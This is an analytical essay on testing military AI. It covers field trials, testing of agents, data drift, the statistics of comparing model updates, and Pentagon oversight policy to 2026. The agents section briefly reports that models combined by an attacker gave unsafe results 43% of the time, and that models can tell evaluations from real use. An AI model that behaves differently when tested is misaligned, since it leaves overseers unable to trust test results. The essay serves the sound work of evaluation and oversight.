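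Pinelis had direct experience of a large field trial from the Marine Corps study of women in combat roles. Marine Corps Combat Development Command's *Analysis of the Integration of Female Marines into Ground Combat Arms* (2015) describes a task force of about 600 Marines. The number of volunteers for the experiment fell from a peak of 382 to 285 by the time the task force deployed for the live trials. Testers compared all-male teams, crews and squads with groups that included women on 134 tasks, such as marching under load and evacuating casualties. On 93 tasks, they found a statistically significant difference between the all-male group and at least one integrated group. The all-male group did better on 88 of these and an integrated group on five, although a public summary by the Marine Corps credited all-male groups with all 93. The summary also gave injury rates of 40.5% for women and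 18.8% for men. The analysts warned that team results can hide individual differences, because men sometimes took over the heaviest parts of a task. The main methodological criticism is that the Marine Corps had not screened the women against a gender-neutral standard for each job. Brookings' *New Marine Corps study inflames the women in combat controversy* endorses this criticism. The results may therefore be accurate for those volunteers but a poor guide to units in which every man and woman has met such a standard. Pinelis is leading the Pentagon's current study of the question, according to The War Horse, a military news outlet.

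Her tactical tests partly make up for the shortage of trials. A test of one aspect of the mission can be much cheaper than a full exercise, so the same budget pays for more tests, although dividing 160 missions into ten small tests adds no information by itself. For example, analysts can watch many hours of video without anyone launching a drone. Twenty missions flown in one week over one valley partly repeat each other, like the 50 frames from one video, and small tests at different sites and in different seasons avoid this problem. Small tests also reveal serious faults while the developers can still fix them cheaply.

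If the developers update the model after every test, ten tests with eight missions of each kind are not equivalent to one test with 80 of each, because they measure ten different models. Testers who analyze each small test separately can also find differences that aren't there. At the 5% level, 20 independent tests of a change with no effect have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. An analyst who copes with jamming in one test and camouflage in another may not cope with both at once at three in the morning, so testers still need the formal operational test to catch such problems.

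### Systems that plan and use tools

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. An agent pursues a goal by planning steps, using software tools and choosing each step based on the last. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from published, mostly American, British and NATO documents, and identified eight underlying assumptions that are less likely to hold for agents. They inferred these problems from the documents and the properties of agents rather than from operational tests, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of them.

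Pinelis's four levels rest on the assumption that what testers learn about a component should remain a good guide once it is part of a larger system. Engineers normally specify in advance what passes between two components, but what passes between two agents may be text that one writes during the mission and the other interprets. In one of the paper's scenarios, a planning system delegates supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different timelines and positions for the same forces, and nobody can see the conflict until the system combines them. The paper also cites an experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3% of an attacker's requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who used them together got unsafe results 43% of the time. For such systems, testers should rely less on results from single components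 and more on tests of the whole system.

Those tests will need many repetitions. A plan with 20 steps that must all succeed, each with an independent 99% chance, succeeds 82% of the time. At 95% a step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Real agents can correct their mistakes or compound them, so testers have to run the whole task repeatedly to estimate the actual success rate. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs. An agent with a lasting memory may also behave differently from one tactical test to the next even if nobody has changed its software, which makes it harder to pool the results.

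Pinelis's category of executive decisions becomes more important here. An agent that reorders a commander's priorities may be responding correctly to new intelligence or may have misunderstood the commander's intent, and the new list can look the same either way. Testers therefore have to examine the steps that led to the list, including which sources the agent consulted. Testing is also harder because some models can recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that all 12 models they studied could tell records of evaluations from records of real use much better than chance.

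Human supervision is the largest gap that Richard and colleagues identify, and they leave the methods for testing it to future work. Pinelis's framework at least gives it a separate level, but she lists factors such as complacency and workload without stating how much of either is acceptable. An officer who must approve an agent's proposals faces the same limit as the analyst with 200 marks an hour, and the proposals may come fastest when the fighting is heaviest.

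Richard and colleagues suggest that testers support narrower claims than that an agent is safe in general, for example that the agent stays within a defined role and that separate software blocks certain actions unless a person has authorised them. Such a block is a form of graceful failure because it works whatever led the agent to attempt the action. It can stop an unauthorised order to move a unit, but not an authorised plan that rests on a misreading of what the commander wanted.

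## Data drift, model updates and the limits of a single acceptance test

In an acceptance test, testers measure a system against fixed criteria, and the buyer uses the result to decide whether to accept it. That result applies to one version of the system under the test conditions, and with machine learning both tend to change. The data the system receives drift from the data the testers used, and its developers keep replacing the model. After enough of either change, the original result provides little evidence about the system now in the field.

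Both changes strengthen the case for Pinelis's adaptive, "cradle-to-grave" testing. The word "drift" does not appear in her 2021 slides, and the detailed account of it comes from other authors. She came closest to the subject when talking about updates at a government event in August 2020, covered by MeriTalk (2020), where she said that "continuous testing and development must take place" and that "you can make a product and then change it".

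### Three kinds of drift

*Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for DataEval, a software library that checks machine learning data, classifies drift by what has changed. Let X be an image and Y its correct label.

Real events often combine three kinds of data drift. In covariate shift, the mix of images, P(X), changes, but the correct label for any given image, P(Y | X), does not. This happens when a detector trained on clear days is flown in fog. In label shift, the frequency of each class, P(Y), changes, but the images within each class look the same as before. In concept drift, the images stay the same but their correct labels change. For example, if the enemy starts driving captured trucks, a truck that the model correctly labelled "friendly" last month may now be hostile.

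Label shift can ruin a detector's usefulness without any change in how well it recognises a target. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 90% of images that contain a target and on 5% of those that don't. In 1,000 images it would then produce:

| Images with a target | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% | 94% |
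| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 95% |

An analyst who learned in the first setting to act on every alarm would be wrong nearly three times out of four in the second. Overall accuracy still rises slightly, because most images are now empty and the detector rarely flags empty images. This would count as an improvement under a contract that specified only overall accuracy.

### Detecting drift without labels

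A drift detector compares a reference sample, usually from the training data, with a recent batch from the field. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time, such as brightness. For each brightness level, it calculates the share of images in each sample that are darker, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose the largest gap is 35 percentage points, at a level that 20% of 1,000 reference images and 55% of 200 new ones fall below. If both samples came from the same source, a gap of more than about 10.5 points would occur only 5% of the time, so the software reports drift.

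Images have far too many features for this to be enough, and tests of single features can miss a change that affects only the relationship between features. One alternative is to train a second model to tell old images from new ones. If it does no better than chance, the test has found no drift. Another is to measure how far the new images lie from their nearest neighbours in the training data, which resembles the distance calculation in the "confidence assessment" that Pinelis described in 2022.

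An alarm from any of these methods means that the data have changed, but the model may still perform as well as before. With 100,000 images in each sample, a gap of 0.6 points would count as statistically significant. To avoid flagging trivial differences, DataEval limits the effective sample size in one of its detectors to 75. The model may also not depend on what has changed. New lighting, for example, can alter every pixel in an image without changing any of the model's answers.

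DataEval can instead track how uncertain the model is about its answers, which avoids many alarms about irrelevant changes. But this method misses images that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Concept drift is even harder to detect, because if the images look the same as before, you can't tell from them that the right answers have changed.

Somebody therefore has to supply correct answers, and field data often arrive without them. Critics of continuous testing can fairly ask what there is to test against. Part of the reply is that unlabelled data still contain some information. In the example above, the share of images that set off an alarm falls from 22% to 6.7%. If the detector still works as well as it did, the share of images with targets is

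(alarm rate − 5%) / (90% − 5%),

which gives 2%. But the alarm rate would also be 6.7% if targets still made up 20% of images and fog had cut the detector's success rate from 90% to 13.5%. In one case the valley is nearly empty, and in the other the detector is nearly blind.

A small labelled sample can distinguish the two. A team that labels about 70 independent images has about an 80% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It has to choose them at random from all the images, including those on which the detector found nothing. If analysts only correct the detector's marks, nobody records the vehicles it missed. Even a careful person may not know whether a dark shape under a net is a truck. So the objection has some merit, and NIST (2026) describes validated methods for monitoring AI after deployment as still "nascent".

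### Testing an updated model

The usual response to drift is to update the model, and the updated model needs its own test. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), DOT&E's manual on testing AI, points out that even retraining on the same data can produce a different model.

Suppose developers retrain a detector, and its score on the same 1,000 test images rises from 900 correct to 910. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.) The update has fixed 40 images that the old model got wrong and broken 30 that it got right. The other 930 don't help to tell the two versions apart, so the standard paired test, McNemar's test, uses only the 70 that changed. If the versions were equally good, a changed image would be as likely to be a fix as a breakage. The test statistic is

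z = (40 − 30) / √(40 + 30) ≈ 1.20,

which gives a p-value of about 0.23. In other words, two equally good versions would differ by this much or more nearly a quarter of the time. If the update had fixed 12 images and broken only two, the same gain of ten images would have given a p-value of about 0.008.

The overall score can also rise while accuracy on an important category falls. Suppose 50 of the test images show air defence launchers and the old model recognised 45 of them. The updated model misses 15 of those 45, and still misses the other five. Accuracy on launchers drops from 90% to 60%, and a pilot would much rather have the old model, even though its overall score is lower. Testers should decide in advance which categories matter most and report each one separately. If they search dozens of categories afterwards, a few will seem to have got worse just by chance.

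Testing many versions on one test set and reporting the best score also tends to overstate accuracy. Suppose the developers train 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and keep the one that scores best on the 1,000 images. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the versions make their errors independently, the best of the 20 will on average score 1.87 standard deviations above its true accuracy, so the developers would report about 91.8%.

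Versions of one model usually share many errors, which reduces the effect. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores would halve it. But a pass mark can make even a small inflation important. If the pass mark is 91%, any one of these versions has about a 16% chance of passing by luck. With independent errors, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 97%.

The remedy is to test the chosen version once on images that played no part in the choice. The team can run the old model on those images too, which keeps the comparison paired. DOT&E's manual calls for an independent test set that the developers never see and that grows over time. Hiding the images isn't enough by itself, because developers who learn every version's score can still pick one that scored well by chance.

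### What Pinelis built for repeated testing

At the JAIC, Pinelis tried to make tests easy enough to repeat. The test harness that her team had bought by May 2020 ran on the Joint Common Foundation, the center's shared platform for AI development. The JAIC planned to extend it from logistics to its other projects and eventually to testers across the Pentagon. Once the software holds the test data and the scoring rules, scoring another version takes little more than computing time. Her October 2021 slides list the harness as joint work with several military laboratories, and a shared "test data capability" as under development with Virginia Tech and the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center. The slides give no budget or completion date for either.

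Pinelis also wanted a standing contract through which any Pentagon office could order testing from industry. According to Edwards (2021), she wanted help automating parts of the process, such as updating algorithms. The JAIC asked for proposals in February 2021. GovConWire's *DOD Issues Potential $250M AI Evaluation Support Contract RFP* (2021) gives a potential value of $249.5 million, a five-year ordering period and a plan for 15 to 25 agreements by July. The services included building test sets, developing test harnesses and analysing model output. In Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Pinelis presented the contract as a way across the "valley of death", where promising prototypes stall before reaching soldiers.

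The awards came about six months late but went to far more companies than planned. In early 2022 the JAIC announced agreements with 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses, worth up to $15 million each. These amounts are limits on orders, not money spent. HigherGov's *Blanket Purchase Agreement W52P1J22A0073*, a database record of the agreement with Scale AI, lists 0% of the overall ceiling as used and an ordering period that now ends in January 2027. The record may be incomplete, but the ceiling is not evidence of how much testing took place.

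### The case for a fixed test

Retesting takes time, and a military that keeps testing may fall behind one that doesn't. Pinelis replied in her slides that the Pentagon "does not need to be fastest" and should develop "fast enough and better". In 2020 she had also warned against taking "so long that the system becomes irrelevant to the warfighter". These limits are sensible, but they don't establish how long a test should take. The harness speeds up only the lowest of her four levels of testing. Analysts still need weeks to get used to a new detector, and tests in winter conditions have to wait for winter.

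Delaying an update to retest it also causes errors, and a tester can estimate how many. If drift has cut the fielded model's accuracy to 75% and an update would raise it to 88%, the delay causes about 130 avoidable errors for every 1,000 images that arrive during the retest. A two-day check for broken categories probably justifies those errors, but a six-month trial may not unless a bad update could get people killed.

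Buyers have different reasons to prefer a single test with a pass mark set in advance. The contractor knows what it has to deliver, and officials who want the system can't lower the pass mark when the results disappoint them. But the first pass mark may be based on the wrong metric. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a slide deck from 2024, after Pinelis had left, tells testers, "Your starting metrics will not be the correct metrics for the system." In its report on military AI testing, CNAS (2025) recommends that programme offices keep revising their key measures with testers and operators.

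A contract can allow for this by setting a procedure for changing measures as well as the required number. It could state who may change a measure and when, and forbid any change between a test and the decision that depends on it. Some limits, such as a ceiling on dangerous failures, should probably never change.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the full acceptance test as a baseline and agree in advance on the events that will trigger further testing. For a vehicle detector, the plan might look like this:

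| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The developers release a new version | Compare it with the old one on the harness, using some fresh images |
| A drift detector raises an alarm | Label a random sample of recent images |
| Accuracy on the labelled sample falls below an agreed floor | Return to an earlier version or a safer mode, and investigate |
| The system gets a new sensor, region or mission | Repeat the tests with users in realistic conditions |

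A drift detector that runs daily at the 5% level will raise about 18 false alarms a year, and people will soon ignore it. At the 0.1% level it will raise one about every three years, but it will take longer to detect real drift. Testers should compare each new version with the baseline as well as with its predecessor. Otherwise, ten updates that each lose half a point could all pass as "no significant change" while the system loses five points in total.

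This plan keeps most of what buyers want from a fixed test. It also fits Pinelis's idea of scaling each step of testing to the mission. It can't respond to a change that no trigger covers, so a sensible version would also give the original result an expiry date.

### Pentagon policy since 2023

Official guidance has moved towards this kind of plan. Pinelis can't take credit for the documents, since she had left the Pentagon by August 2023, when ChinaTalk's *How Can the Pentagon Trust AI?* (2023) introduced her as an engineer at Johns Hopkins. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the full Air Force study, concluded that retrained models need regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken what used to work, and warned that treating AI requirements like hardware requirements would probably cause unnecessary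 delays. May Casterline, who co-chaired the committee, told Federal News Network that testing at defined milestones could not keep up with models retrained at the pace of events on the ground.

DOT&E's manual of December 2024 turned much of this into policy. Programme managers must set criteria that trigger new operational testing after fielding. Testers must "enable timely detection of data drift" and support ways of returning to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. The manual leaves the thresholds to each programme, so a programme could comply with a weak trigger. The Department of Defense's developmental testing guidebook, issued two months later, lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons results are hard to generalise, and favours a continuum of testing over a series of separate events.

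The office behind the manual then lost about half its staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo dated 27 May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. It previously had 94 people, a defence official told DefenseScoop. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025), Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

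The armed services can still retest models after the cuts, because their own test agencies carry out operational tests. But fewer people are left to review test plans and notice when a programme ignores its own triggers, and frequent updates give them more to review. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary critical of the cuts, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that DOT&E has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

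In January 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, also set a deadline that leaves little time for testing. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's new AI strategy calls for "AI model parity", meaning that the latest commercial models should be in use within 30 days of their public release. There is a good case for hurrying, because a model may fall well behind its successors during a long delay. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that Microsoft once took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on the government's top-secret cloud.

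Thirty days is enough for automated tests on stored data if the tests already exist. It is hardly enough for a trial with users. The trial described earlier, with 80 missions with the system and 80 without it, would require more than five missions a day. If a vendor releases a model every three months and an operational test takes four, the results will always be for a model that the vendor has already replaced. DOT&E's manual doesn't cover generative AI, including the chatbots and agents that the deadline mainly concerns, so it doesn't require retesting for the models that change fastest.

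The CDAO could close some of this gap, but its responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Kane and Chaudhry propose that Congress fund independent test centres to repeat adversarial tests on every new version of a model. They would give frequently updated models provisional security approval by default, but keep a separate check on whether each model works.

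Kane and Chaudhry's main example is Project Maven, where Pinelis began her work on AI. In a 2024 evaluation by an Army corps, the most recent public result they know of, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In 2026 American forces used Maven, by then combined with a commercial language model, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. The system may have improved a great deal in those two years, but the 2024 score can't show whether it did.
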